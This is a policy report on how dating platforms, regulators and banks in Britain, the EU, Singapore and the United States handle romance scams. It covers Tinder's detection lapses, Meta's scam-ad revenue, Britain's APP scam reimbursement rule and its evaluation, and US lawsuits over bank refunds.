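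Tinder also seems to have helped scammers find an audience. Greig (2026), in *Congressional probe faults Match Group for failing to rein in dating app scams*, reports that the median scammer's profile views rose by more than 700% between May 2024 and December 2025. That rise is weak evidence by itself, because Tinder may have become better at catching crude fakes early, leaving the scammers who last longest and collect the most views. But the committee also concluded that Tinder was more likely to show people a bad actor's profile than an ordinary user's, and that Match "knew" this. Recommendation systems are presumably built to promote profiles that are attractive and always active, as a scammer's invented profile can be.

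The committee attributed the failures to neglect. Internal documents indicated that Tinder had gone years without updating most of the machine learning models it used to detect scammers. According to Bahamonde, one document from August 2025 said that several models had not been retrained on recent data and that their performance had suffered. A researcher at an AI safety company told the committee's staff that Tinder would need to retrain them at least monthly. Match's own staff also found that scammers could quickly get around its patchwork of detection rules, and its human moderators had to deal with too many false alarms.

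Retraining matters because scammers adapt. A model trained on profiles from 2021 learns the photographs, phrases and sign-up patterns that scammers used then, and misses new ones. The Romance Scam Prevention Act begins with the service's own judgment, so it depends heavily on how well the service maintains these systems, but it doesn't regulate that maintenance.

Match rejects much of this. Yoel Roth, its head of trust and safety, said that the report "mischaracterizes" the company's investment in safety, and that Match had made the largest safety advances in its history during the inquiry. In another statement, the company called the claim about old models "false and misleading". Match also says that much of the work, including its new face checks, began before the committee got involved. It introduced 169 automated rules in 2026 and improved 108 others. It began deploying new detection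 models in the second half of 2025.

Both sides could be partly right. The finding that Match neglected its models is hard to dismiss because it comes from Match's own documents, but a company can neglect its systems for years and then improve them quickly. Whether the inquiry caused the improvement is less clear. Greig reports that Match introduced one newer model in early 2026, after the committee had pressed it, but the face checks were already on their way when the senators wrote.

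### Face Check

Since October 2025, new Tinder users have had to pass Face Check, a video-selfie test that Match has since extended to Hinge. The user records a short video, and the software checks that it shows a real person who matches the profile's photographs. It also looks for the same face on other accounts, to stop one person from running several profiles and to keep banned members from coming back.

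Match told the committee that pilots of Face Check had cut users' interactions with scam accounts by 70% in the United States. It says the full launch reduced exposure to bad actors by roughly 60% in every market. *How Match Group is Strengthening Safety Measures to Protect Users From Scams*, from the international anti-scam alliance GASA, adds that reports involving bad actors fell by over 40%.

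These would be large effects, and Face Check plausibly had a large effect on mass-produced accounts. But all of the figures come from Match, and the first two depend on Match recognising bad actors, so they miss any scammer who passes the check and is never caught. The drop in user reports is better evidence because it doesn't rely on Match's detection, and it is also the smallest of the three figures.

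The committee's investigators also objected that Match lumped scammers together with spam when it described its progress. A man in a scam compound can pass a video selfie check, but a spam bot advertising a pornographic site can't, so most of the 60% drop in matches could come from blocking bots. The committee's own headline figure of 1.5 million "scammers and other bad actors" also includes accounts that aren't romance scammers. Even if matches with such accounts fell by 60%, about 600,000 of the accounts would still match with someone in a similar nine-month period.

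The important change from Tinder's older selfie check, which Roth had said was easy for a human to pass, is the search for duplicate faces. A scam compound with 300 workers could once have run thousands of profiles. If each face can be used for only one account, the compound has to find a new person whenever Tinder bans one, which raises its costs a good deal but doesn't stop it.

The check also produces a badge, which users may trust too much. A post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, pointed out in April 2026 that a single matching photo is enough to earn it. A scammer could put one real photo of himself among several flattering pictures of somebody else, and Tinder would still mark the profile as verified. Even a profile with only genuine photos can have an invented job, age and purpose. Carol can learn from the badge that a real person with roughly this face opened the account, but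 not whether he is lying to her.

### Laws that require removal

Four other laws require platforms to take content down, at least in some circumstances. They differ most in who has to act first.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK Online Safety Act | The service learns of illegal content; it must also work to prevent fraud beforehand | "Swiftly" | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
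| EU Digital Services Act | A notice that makes the illegality clear, or other actual knowledge | "Expeditiously" | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Singapore Online Criminal Harms Act | An order from the authorities | Set in the order | S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day, for ignoring a directive to take anti-scam measures |
| US Take It Down Act | A valid request from the person in an intimate image | 48 hours | Over $50,000 per violation |
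| US Romance Scam Prevention Act (warning only) | The service's own fraud ban | 24 hours, or three days | Over $50,000 per violation |

Of these laws, only the British one makes an ordinary dating site look for fraud before anyone complains. Since March 2025, services where users can post or send messages have had to assess the risk of fraud, take proportionate steps to prevent it, and remove illegal content once they know about it. Ofcom, the British regulator, could therefore ask Tinder why its models were out of date, which the FTC can't do under the Romance Scam Prevention Act. A separate duty covers fraudulent paid advertising, but it applies only to the largest services, and Ofcom left it for a later phase.

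Ofcom's early fines did not concern fraud. In late 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, and the pornography company AVS Group £1 million for weak age checks. There is also little sign that the Act has reduced romance scams, as British banks recorded new highs in both cases and losses in 2025. This is weak evidence against the Act, because its duties began in March and many of those scams had started years earlier. The Act does not provide compensation to victims like Carol.

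The EU's Digital Services Act is a more conventional notice and takedown rule. Anyone can report content to a platform, and a platform that ignores a sufficiently clear report can lose its protection from liability for that content. The Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. Unlike the American warning law, the Act also protects accused users. Platforms must give them reasons for removing their content, and all but the smallest platforms must let them appeal.

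Notice and takedown works poorly against romance scams because it relies on the victim to send the notice. Carol had no reason to report Mark because she thought he loved her. The people who can report a scammer early are targets who saw through him and people whose photographs he stole, but their reports help only if the platform acts on them. European law has no equivalent of the American warning for people who talked to a fraudster, but it has a similar rule for shopping. An online marketplace that learns that a trader sold an illegal product through it must tell the consumers who bought the product in the previous six months.

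The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the Act. Part of the case concerned the blue checkmark, which X sold without meaningfully checking who the buyers were. The Commission said this exposed people to scams, including impersonation. The case is a warning to any company whose "verified" badge suggests more than the company has checked, although Tinder does check users' faces. In October 2025 the Commission had reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard for users to report illegal content. It is hard to say whether any of this has reduced fraud.

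Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act lets the authorities order a platform to block an account or remove content, and for scams they need only suspect that someone is preparing one. In September 2025 the police went further and ordered Meta to introduce measures, including stronger facial recognition, against Facebook accounts and advertisements that impersonated government office holders. Meta faced a fine if it did not comply by the end of that month.

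This approach is quick and doesn't rely on a company's willingness to act, but the police have to know about the scam. That is more likely when a scammer impersonates a minister than when a scammer invents an identity. Singapore's police recorded 26% fewer scams in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, and losses fell by about 13%. Banks and phone companies also introduced measures during that period, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the orders. The fall also came before the order to Meta.

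The Take It Down Act sets the firmest deadline but has the narrowest scope. Since May 2026, platforms in the United States have had to remove an intimate image, whether real or made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The law can help a romance scam victim if the scammer carries out a threat to publish intimate pictures she sent him, but it can't help her recover money or get his profile removed.

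A 48-hour limit is workable there because the person in the picture knows she didn't consent and can say so. A dating site that receives a complaint about Mark has to decide whether he is a fraudster or a former girlfriend reported him because she dislikes him. Even for images, EFF and other digital rights groups warned that platforms would take down lawful material to avoid penalties. A similar deadline for suspected scammers would produce many more mistakes, unless it required only a temporary suspension while the site investigated.

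### Meta's revenue from scam advertising

A company may comply with a removal duty only as far as doing so serves its financial interest. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta estimated that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

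According to the same documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems put the likelihood that he was a fraudster at 95% or higher. It charged higher prices to those it merely suspected, which was supposed to discourage them. Like Match with its flagged accounts, Meta had identified likely scammers and went on earning money from their activity. The team that vetted suspicious advertisers in early 2025 was reportedly not allowed to take measures that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue.

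In a document from late 2024, Meta also estimated that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, and noted that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion. If those estimates were right, the penalties would have equaled less than two months' revenue from these advertisements.

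The maximum penalties in Europe are much larger than that. Ten per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue is about $16 billion and 6% is about $10 billion. Both exceed a year's income from the riskier advertisements. But a company weighs the fine it expects rather than the maximum, and no regulator has imposed anything close to these sums for fraud. Singapore's S$1 million penalty is roughly what the riskier advertisements earned Meta worldwide in an hour, but Singapore is a small part of Meta's market, and it can also order internet providers to block a service that disobeys.

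Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements, but didn't provide a corrected figure. He also said the 0.15% limit came from a revenue projection and was not a hard rule. Meta said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

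The reply fairly answers the $16 billion figure, which included advertisements for banned goods as well as scams. It is a weaker answer to the comparison between revenue and fines, which matters more to anyone designing a law. Meta also planned to cut such advertisements' share of its revenue from about 10% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and about 6% a year later, a pace that protected its income.

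A romance scammer with a free profile doesn't pay Meta directly, as an advertiser does, but Meta still handled ordinary complaints poorly. Reuters reported that in 2023 users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Under a notice and takedown rule, each of those reports could have triggered a duty to act. Such a rule would have changed little unless Meta stood to lose more money by ignoring a report than by reviewing it.

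The Romance Scam Prevention Act's penalty is large enough that dating services will probably send the warnings it requires. Each missed warning could bring a penalty of over $50,000, far more than the cost of an email, and a service that failed to send a thousand would in theory face more than $50 million. The Act requires nothing else, so a service faces no penalty under it for never banning a scammer, however many members report him. To change that, a legislature would have to penalise services for ignoring reports or, as some countries have begun to do, make platforms help reimburse victims.

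## Why did Britain make banks repay scam victims, and what happened when it did?

Britain made banks repay scam victims because its courts would not and a voluntary scheme left out too many people. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of APP scams, up to £85,000 per claim. In the first year, losses to the scams the rule covers fell by about a fifth, and victims recovered more of what they lost. It is too early to tell whether romance scams fell too, because many victims still believe in the relationship and so have not reported a scam.

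### The voluntary code of 2019

British banks normally have to refund unauthorised payments, but until 2019 they usually owed scam victims nothing for payments the victims had authorised themselves. The consumer group Which? made a formal complaint about this in September 2016. The Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees Britain's payment networks, then brought banks and consumer groups together to write a code, which took effect in May 2019.

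Banks that signed the code promised to look for scams, warn customers and refund victims. They could refuse a refund in some cases, such as when the customer had ignored a warning. The victim's bank generally paid for the refund and the bank that held the scammer's account paid nothing, although it had opened the account and could see the money arrive and leave.

The code covered about 90% of relevant payments by 2022, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned. In 2023 the signatories refunded 68% of what their customers lost, while firms outside the code refunded 17%, not counting TSB, a bank with its own refund guarantee. Rates also varied among the signatories, from 49% to 85%, so a victim's chance of a refund depended heavily on her bank.

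### Philipp v Barclays

A victim whose bank refused to pay could try suing it for negligence, but in July 2023 the Supreme Court ruled out most such claims. The case began when a fraudster posing as an official investigator convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that their savings were at risk. In March 2018, on her instructions, Barclays sent £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She sued, arguing that the bank should have recognised the signs of fraud and held the payments.

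She relied on the Quincecare duty, which forbids a bank from carrying out an instruction if it has good reason to suspect that the person giving it is defrauding the customer. The typical example is a company director who tries to empty the company's account. In 2022 the Court of Appeal thought the duty could also protect a customer who had been tricked into giving the instruction herself.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A director has no authority to steal from his company, so a bank that suspects theft has to check that the company authorised the payment. But Mrs Philipp had full authority over her own money and gave a clear instruction, so the bank had to carry it out promptly, whether or not the payment was wise. The court let her pursue only a narrower claim, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money once it knew of the fraud.

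The court said that whether banks should bear these losses was a question of social policy for regulators, the government and Parliament. Parliament had already answered it two weeks earlier, in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which required the Payment Systems Regulator to make firms reimburse victims. Regulation was probably the better way to do it, because a regulator can set a cap, a deadline and a formula for dividing the cost between two banks, whereas a court deciding one negligence claim can't. But the new rule wouldn't have helped Mrs Philipp, because it doesn't cover payments abroad.

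### What the rule requires

| Element | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Who can claim | Individuals, businesses with fewer than ten staff, and charities with an annual income under £1 million |
| Payments covered | Transfers between British accounts through Faster Payments, the near-instant system that most people use, or CHAPS, a system for large payments |
| Payments not covered | International transfers, card payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers within one bank, and transfers to an account the customer controls |
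| Cap | £85,000 per claim |
| Excess | Up to £100 per claim, if the victim's bank chooses to deduct it |
| Claim period | 13 months from the last fraudulent payment |
| Deadline | Five business days. The bank can pause the clock to ask for information, but must close the claim by the 35th business day |
| Who pays | The victim's bank refunds her and recovers half from the firm that received the money |
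| Exception | The customer failed, through gross negligence, to meet the standard of caution |
| Vulnerable customers | The exception and the excess don't apply if the vulnerability materially affected the customer's ability to protect herself |

The Bank of England wrote the equivalent rules for CHAPS, the payment system it runs. Fewer than 200 APP scams a year go through CHAPS, so nearly everything known about the reimbursement requirement concerns Faster Payments.

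The standard of caution has four parts. The customer must consider clear warnings that a payment is likely to be a scam, report the fraud promptly, answer the bank's reasonable questions, and agree to a police report if the bank asks for one. Gross negligence means far more than ordinary carelessness, so a victim who clicked through a routine warning should still get her money back. One bank told regulators that it had never refused a claim for gross negligence because the threshold was "extremely high". It also pointed out that only one of the four parts concerns what the customer does while paying.

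A bank can also refuse a claim it finds to be false, or one that is really a dispute about poor goods or services. A romance scam will rarely look like such a dispute.

The equal split was the biggest change for banks that had signed the code. They were already refunding many of their own customers, but now they also had to pay half the refund when another bank's customer sent money to a scammer's account with them.

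The regulator first planned a cap of £415,000, then the most the Financial Ombudsman Service could award a customer in a complaint against a bank. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* recounts that the regulator cut the cap to £85,000 weeks before the rule began, after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. The regulator had forecast that the cut would reduce guaranteed refunds by £30 million a year. But at the firms that Frontier Economics studied, only 108 refundable claims exceeded £85,000 in the first year, and the higher cap would have returned another £4.9 million. That figure could rise as victims of longer and larger scams come forward.

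### Carol's claim

Carol sent Mark £20,000 in four transfers to other British banks, and then £10,000 abroad. Suppose she reports the scam a month after the last payment. The four British transfers form one claim, well below the cap, so her bank can deduct the £100 excess only once. Her bank would pay her £19,900 and recover £9,950 from the banks that received the money. If Mark used a different bank for each transfer, each bank would owe about £2,490. Carol would probably have her refund within a week, since firms close 82% of claims within five business days.

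If Carol was recently widowed and Mark exploited her grief, her bank might have to treat her as vulnerable. It would then have to refund the full £20,000. It also couldn't rely on the gross negligence exception, even if its staff had phoned to tell her that Mark was almost certainly a fraudster.

The rule doesn't cover the £10,000 Carol sent abroad, and after Philipp she can't sue her bank merely for sending it. The bank is also unlikely to get the money back from the scammer. Even for refundable claims within Britain, victims' banks recovered only 16% of the money. Her best chance is to complain to the ombudsman, who can also consider good industry practice. Some banks objected to regulators that the ombudsman had sided with customers over payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rule also excludes. Carol could argue that a careful bank would have questioned a foreign payment that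 followed four unusual transfers of £5,000.

She would do much worse if Mark had been running a romance-baiting scam. She might then have moved the £20,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange account in her own name and sent it to his fake investment site from there. Her bank could refuse the whole claim because it had paid an account that she controlled. If Mark had set up the account or operated it for her, she could reply that he controlled it. Banks and exchanges disagree about what control means, so two victims with the same story can get different answers.

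The dating app and the AI persona service would owe nothing under the rule in any version of the story.

### What happened to losses

Frontier Economics, a consultancy, published its evaluation in July 2026. It obtained monthly data from 23 payment firms that together handle 95% of Faster Payments, and interviewed 25 firms and other organisations. It compared April to December 2023, before the regulator published the final rules, with October 2024 to September 2025, the first year under them. It treated the nine months in between as a transition period because firms were already preparing for the rules.

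The evaluation dates each scam by when the victim paid, whereas UK Finance's figures go by when the bank closed the case. Victims hadn't yet reported all the recent scams when the firms supplied their data in December 2025. To compare older and recent scams fairly, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months of paying, which make up about 80% of the known losses from 2023.

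It then fitted a regression that models each month's losses as a 2023 baseline plus adjustments for the transition period, the period under the rule, and the months from June to September, when scams peak. The adjustment for the rule was a reduction of £6.1 million a month, which is 21% of the baseline, or about £73 million a year. Moving the transition period by three months in either direction changes the monthly reduction to £5.5 million or £7.0 million, so the result doesn't depend much on the dates chosen.

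The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. At an average of 1.7 payments per scam, that is roughly 35,000 fewer scams a year. But the number of payments rose again in 2025, and in June passed the 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from low-value purchase scams, in which the buyer pays for goods that never arrive. Some firms also said that fraudsters had begun splitting large payments into smaller ones to avoid detection.

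The fall in losses looks real, but it is harder to say how much of it the rule caused. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there were no unaffected firms for comparison. Banks had also been extending a service that checks the recipient's name, although the largest had offered it since 2020. Scams from the summer of 2025 had less than six months to come to light before the firms supplied their data. Unless the consultants corrected for that, the fall would look somewhat larger than it was.

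The best evidence that the rule worked is that the firms with the worst records in 2023 made the biggest improvements. The five firms that received the most scam money relative to their size that year cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five that received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all. The firms whose customers sent the most money to scammers also improved the most. This isn't conclusive, because firms with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

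The interviews make the link more convincing. One firm outside the old code had expected its annual losses to rise to £15 million or £20 million under the rule. Its chief executive led a review of its defences, and the firm began holding risky payments and monitoring incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half the forecast. A bank that had signed the code said it would have made most of its changes to outgoing payments anyway, but that the equal split gave it a better business case for catching scammers' accounts. Firms have some reason to tell a regulator's consultants that they responded well, but these accounts fit the figures.

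### Why the refund rate is 65%, 88% or 97%

Frontier Economics found that firms refunded 65% of APP scam losses under the rule, up from 54% before. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports 88% on its public dashboard, or £316 million between October 2024 and March 2026. In its response to the evaluation, the regulator reports 97% for claims within the rule's scope. These figures are compatible because they leave out different losses.

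| Refund rate | Source | What it is a share of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | Payment Systems Regulator | Claims within the rule's scope |
| 88% | Payment Systems Regulator | All the money in claims that the bank accepted at least in part, including amounts under the excess or over the cap |
| 65% | Frontier Economics | All confirmed scam payments between British accounts, including many to cryptocurrency exchanges and to victims' own accounts |

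The excess and the cap can explain most of the gap between 88% and 97%. In the first year, firms refunded about 157,000 claims, worth £167 million. They applied the excess to between 53% and 93% of claims, depending on the type of firm, which would total at most £8 million to £15 million. Unrefunded losses above the cap add about £5 million. Together, these amounts make up 7 to 10% of the money at stake.

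The 65% is the most useful of the three figures for judging how the rule affected victims, because the consultants could also calculate it for the period before the rule. The 88% is a poor measure of how often banks refuse people. Victims reported about 438,000 claims over those 18 months, and banks accepted only 301,500 of them as refundable.

None of the three includes money sent abroad. The regulator's dashboard would show Carol's claim as almost fully refunded (£19,900 of £20,000), although she recovered only 66% of what she lost.

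How much victims get back still depends heavily on which bank they use. Under the rule, firms that had signed the old code refunded 73% of losses, while the others refunded 35%, up from 16%. Individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%. Some of that variation comes from differences in record-keeping and in how many customers buy cryptocurrency, but some comes from how firms judge claims. One firm rejected 28% of claims by value because the customer hadn't been cautious enough, while most large firms rejected under 1% for that reason. The share of claimants classed as vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38% across firms.

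### What is known about romance scams

Frontier Economics says it can't draw conclusions about long-running scams because victims hadn't yet reported many of those that took place under the rule. Romance scams are among the slowest to come to light. They made up only about 7% of APP scam losses and little more than 1% of cases in 2025, according to UK Finance, so they could have risen sharply while total losses still fell by 21%.

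The figures conflict on whether romance scams have declined. The consultants' breakdown by type of scam shows that romance scam losses had fallen since April 2023, but it makes recent months look better than they were because it didn't give victims in every month the same six months to come forward. UK Finance objected that the evaluation under-reports romance scams, and said its own figures show them increasing significantly. Those figures can make the period since the rule began look worse than it was, because many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 began before the rule did.

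Both could therefore be right. In two or three years, when most of the victims will have realised they were scammed, a recount of romance scam payments from late 2024 and 2025 would settle the question. Until then, there is no good evidence on whether the rule has reduced romance scams.

Making banks repay victims may have a smaller effect on romance scams than on other scams. One bank's app now shows customers whether the bank is really calling them. This feature and new detection rules helped cut reports of scammers posing as the bank by more than 70%. An app can't check in the same way whether an online partner is real. Bank staff instead try to talk customers into doubting the scammer's story, which they call "breaking the spell". Firms said that this can take several calls, some lasting hours, and that some customers still insist on paying.

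But a typical romance scam involves many payments, which give the victim's bank more chances to intervene. The equal split also gives the receiving bank a reason to close the scammer's account after the first payment, which it can do without anyone having to persuade the victim that it's a scam.

The average case in UK Finance's figures is about £6,200, so few romance scam victims will reach the cap. The 13-month limit is a bigger risk to their refunds. Refundee, a company that handles victims' claims, found that its clients who had lost money to investment scams took as long as 18 months on average to report them, though people who hire such a company may be slower or have harder cases than most. The period runs from the last fraudulent payment, so a victim who is still paying is in time to claim, but one who ran out of money and kept waiting for the scammer for more than 13 months is not.

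### Did customers become careless?

Before the rule began, some in the industry predicted that guaranteed refunds would make people less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. There is little sign of this so far. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer had been too careless. The share of claims from people who had claimed before was already rising, and it didn't rise faster under the rule.

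This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody recorded rejections for carelessness in the same way before October 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 3%. Some banks also say they suspect carelessness more often than they can prove it. A better reason to doubt that the rule made people careless is that few people knew about it. In a survey for the regulator in January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and only about half of recent victims had tried to get their money back.

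That could change as more people learn about refunds. In the same survey, 53% of people who had received a refund for an earlier scam were confident of getting another, compared with 30% of victims who hadn't. Several firms expected any moral hazard to appear first in small purchases, such as trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace. Moral hazard is much less plausible in romance scams. Carol sent the money because she trusted Mark, and if she didn't think she was taking a risk, she had no reason to consider whether she would be refunded.

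Another worry is that some customers pretend to be victims. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter among 18 firms, but the entire increase came from a few medium-sized and large firms outside the old code. Banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, although they say false claims are hard to detect in five days.

The evaluation also found no clear evidence that the rule had driven firms out of the market. Firms paid out about the same total in refunds as before, because losses fell while the share they refunded rose. Three firms faced materially higher refund costs, equal to 2.6% of revenue in the worst case. One year of data can't settle whether the rule will drive firms away, because a growing firm might take several years to give up and others might decide not to enter the market.

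### Objections to the rule

Banks object that they pay for frauds that begin elsewhere. The regulator's 2024 data, like UK Finance's, only partly support this objection, because most scams begin online but those scams account for less than a third of the money lost. Scams that began with phone calls or texts made up 12% of cases but 31% of the money lost. Neither platforms nor phone companies contribute to the refunds.

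That is a good reason to make platforms pay as well, which some other countries are trying, but not to exempt banks. The bank that receives the money has let a criminal open or use an account, and the firms that had done the least to prevent this improved the most once it cost them money. But the rule gives a dating site no reason to remove Mark before he asks for anything.

Another objection is that fraud moves to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses to scams that sent money abroad were stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. That £39 million increase is more than half the fall that the evaluation credits to the rule. Reported cases of scams between two accounts at the same bank rose from under 2,000 to nearly 18,000, though most were small. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing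 since early 2023, and the main figures already include many of them.

Most of the people the consultants interviewed believed that fraudsters had changed tactics because of the rule, but nobody can say how much of the increase it caused. The change harms victims more than the totals show, because if Mark's British accounts keep closing and he asks Carol to pay a foreign one instead, she loses her right to a refund.

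Whether the rule was worth its cost also depends on displacement. Firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. Subtracting that from the £73 million fall in losses leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The consultants then added £18 million for a similar fall in scams that victims hadn't yet reported, and subtracted the whole £39 million increase in foreign losses. The result ranges from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million. They still think the true figure is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That is plausible, but no one has measured it. The estimate also omits the distress that the prevented scams would have caused.

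The harm from delaying honest payments is missing too. Firms told the consultants that they now ask more questions, hold more payments and freeze more accounts, especially for transfers abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges. One said it had frozen more payments than ever. A delay can stop a small business from paying its staff, and a frozen account can leave a housebound customer unable to pay her bills. Since the end of October 2024, the law has also let banks hold a payment for longer when they suspect fraud.

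No firm supplied comparable figures on how many legitimate payments it had delayed. The harm from delays appears modest, since the number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the rule's first year and the ombudsman reported few complaints about delays. But before the rule began, the regulator estimated that delays and extra checks would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. If that estimate was right, including those costs would change the headline net benefit to between a net cost of £8 million and a net benefit of £23 million.

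### The December 2026 consultation

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) planned to consult on changes in December 2026, announce its decisions in May 2027 and put any changes into effect within the following six months. The consultation would cover claims that banks can't resolve within 35 business days, and would consider clearer guidance on customer caution, civil disputes and transfers to a victim's own account. The guidance on transfers matters most to victims of romance-baiting, because their refunds can depend on who controlled a cryptocurrency account.

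The plan also covers "returns from investment", which presumably means whether a bank can deduct from the refund any early withdrawals that a fake investment site allowed. The regulator said it would discuss the 13-month limit with banks and consumer groups over the summer, but didn't commit to changing it. It also plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use to find victims, and may collect it every year. The published plan doesn't propose covering payments abroad or making platforms share the cost.

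## How do other countries divide the loss?

Outside Britain, romance scam victims usually bear the whole loss unless they can show that a company did something wrong. In the United States, their right to a refund depends on who made the transfer. Singapore's loss-sharing scheme excludes romance scams, and the EU's new rules will cover few of them. Australia's scheme covers them but pays victims only if a firm broke its duties.

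### The Electronic Fund Transfer Act

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 makes American banks refund unauthorised electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The Act limits a customer's loss to $50 if she promptly reports that someone has stolen access to her account, according to *Banks' responsibility for scams* by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance.

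National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act* quotes the Act's definition of an unauthorised transfer as one that "a person other than the consumer" started without actual authority and that gave the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave their card or code, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. But the official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the Act, treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the card or code from the consumer by fraud.

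A victim who makes the transfer herself falls outside the definition, even if a scammer deceived her. In Cook v. USAA, a 2023 case that ALFA International describes, a scammer tricked a customer into sending him money in two transfers. The bank declined to investigate, and the court dismissed the claim because the customer had authorised both.

So a victim's right to a refund can depend on who sends the money. If Carol banked in America and "Mark" got her to tell him her password, then sent himself $20,000 by ordinary electronic transfer, her bank would normally have to refund her. If he got her to send the money herself, the bank would owe her nothing. She is no more careless in the second case, and arguably less so, since she never gave away her password. The distinction made more sense in 1978, when the typical danger was a thief with a stolen card.

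### New York v. Citibank

Banks and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, disagree about whether the Act protects customers when a thief sends a wire transfer, the usual way to move a large sum quickly. The Act exempts transfers through a service "not designed primarily to transfer funds on behalf of a consumer". *Strategies to Prevent Payment Fraud* (2025), from the consumer lawyers' group NCLC, points out that the Act never directly exempts wires. Under Regulation E, however, the exemption covers them.

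If the Act doesn't apply, the customer has to rely on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) explains that under Article 4A the court asks whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith. If it did, an innocent customer can be left with the loss.

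James sued Citibank over scammers who had got into customers' accounts online and wired the money out. In January 2025 Judge Paul Oetken refused to dismiss her main claim. He held that the exemption doesn't cover a fraudulent payment order that takes money out of a consumer's account, even if a wire between banks follows it. According to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Must Face New York Lawsuit Over Handling of Fraud Scams* (2025), he thought Congress wanted to protect consumers from frauds involving technology they may not understand, and that banks could better bear the risk.

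Manatt's *Federal Courts Split on Whether the Electronic Funds Transfer Act Applies* reports that a California court took the opposite view in *Jung*, holding that the Act doesn't apply to consumer wires at all. A fraudster posing as a bank representative had persuaded the plaintiff's spouse to complete identity checks, which let the fraudster wire $110,000 out of the couple's account.

The Second Circuit agreed in September 2025 to hear Citibank's appeal before trial. At the April 2026 hearing, the judges "seemed responsive" to the bank's argument that the exemption covers a wire from end to end, according to Perera's *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026). The appeal was still pending on 4 May, when Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026) appeared.

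Even a complete victory for New York would do little for romance scam victims who sent the money themselves, because the scammers made the transfers in that case. A Texas man who fell for a romance scam on social media sued the same bank on different grounds, accusing it of ignoring warning signs while scammers took nearly $4 million from his family trusts. A federal judge dismissed his suit in June 2026, according to Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*.

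### The suits against Zelle's operator and PNC

James is suing Early Warning Services, which runs the Zelle payment network and belongs to seven large banks, on a theory that could help people who authorised their payments. She alleges that consumers lost more than $1 billion to fraud on Zelle between 2019 and 2022, and that the company delayed basic safeguards for four years after they were first proposed.

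The CFPB dropped a similar case "with prejudice" in March 2025, so it can't file that case again (Rust, 2026, *Statement for the Record*). James sued that August under New York law, and on 20 July 2026 Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond let nearly all of James's case go ahead.

Early Warning Services had argued that it only ran a network and wasn't liable for what it called "passive nonfeasance". The judge held that James had alleged misconduct by the company itself, in how it designed, monitored and marketed Zelle. Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (2026) reports that the marketing included the line "backed by the banks, so you know it's secure". The judge also noted that the company had conceded that it keeps fees from fraudulent transactions.

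This resembles the claims about companies' own statements that have sometimes survived a Section 230 defense. A state can bring such a claim more easily than a victim can, because James can rely on a pattern across the whole network, while Carol would have to show that a slogan or a missing safeguard caused her own loss.

The ruling settles little so far, because the judge had to assume that Attorney General James's allegations were true. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to New York's liberal standards for letting a case proceed. Zelle says that reports of fraud have always been exceptionally low, that other courts have rejected the same claims, and that it will appeal.

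In New Jersey, 76-year-old Jeffrey Maas is suing PNC Bank over $390,000 that he lost to an impersonation scam in June 2024. It began with a fake bill for antivirus software. The scammers then convinced him that they had mistakenly paid him a huge refund, which he had to return in gold coins. He went to his PNC branch twice to pay for gold, then handed the coins to a man who came to his house.

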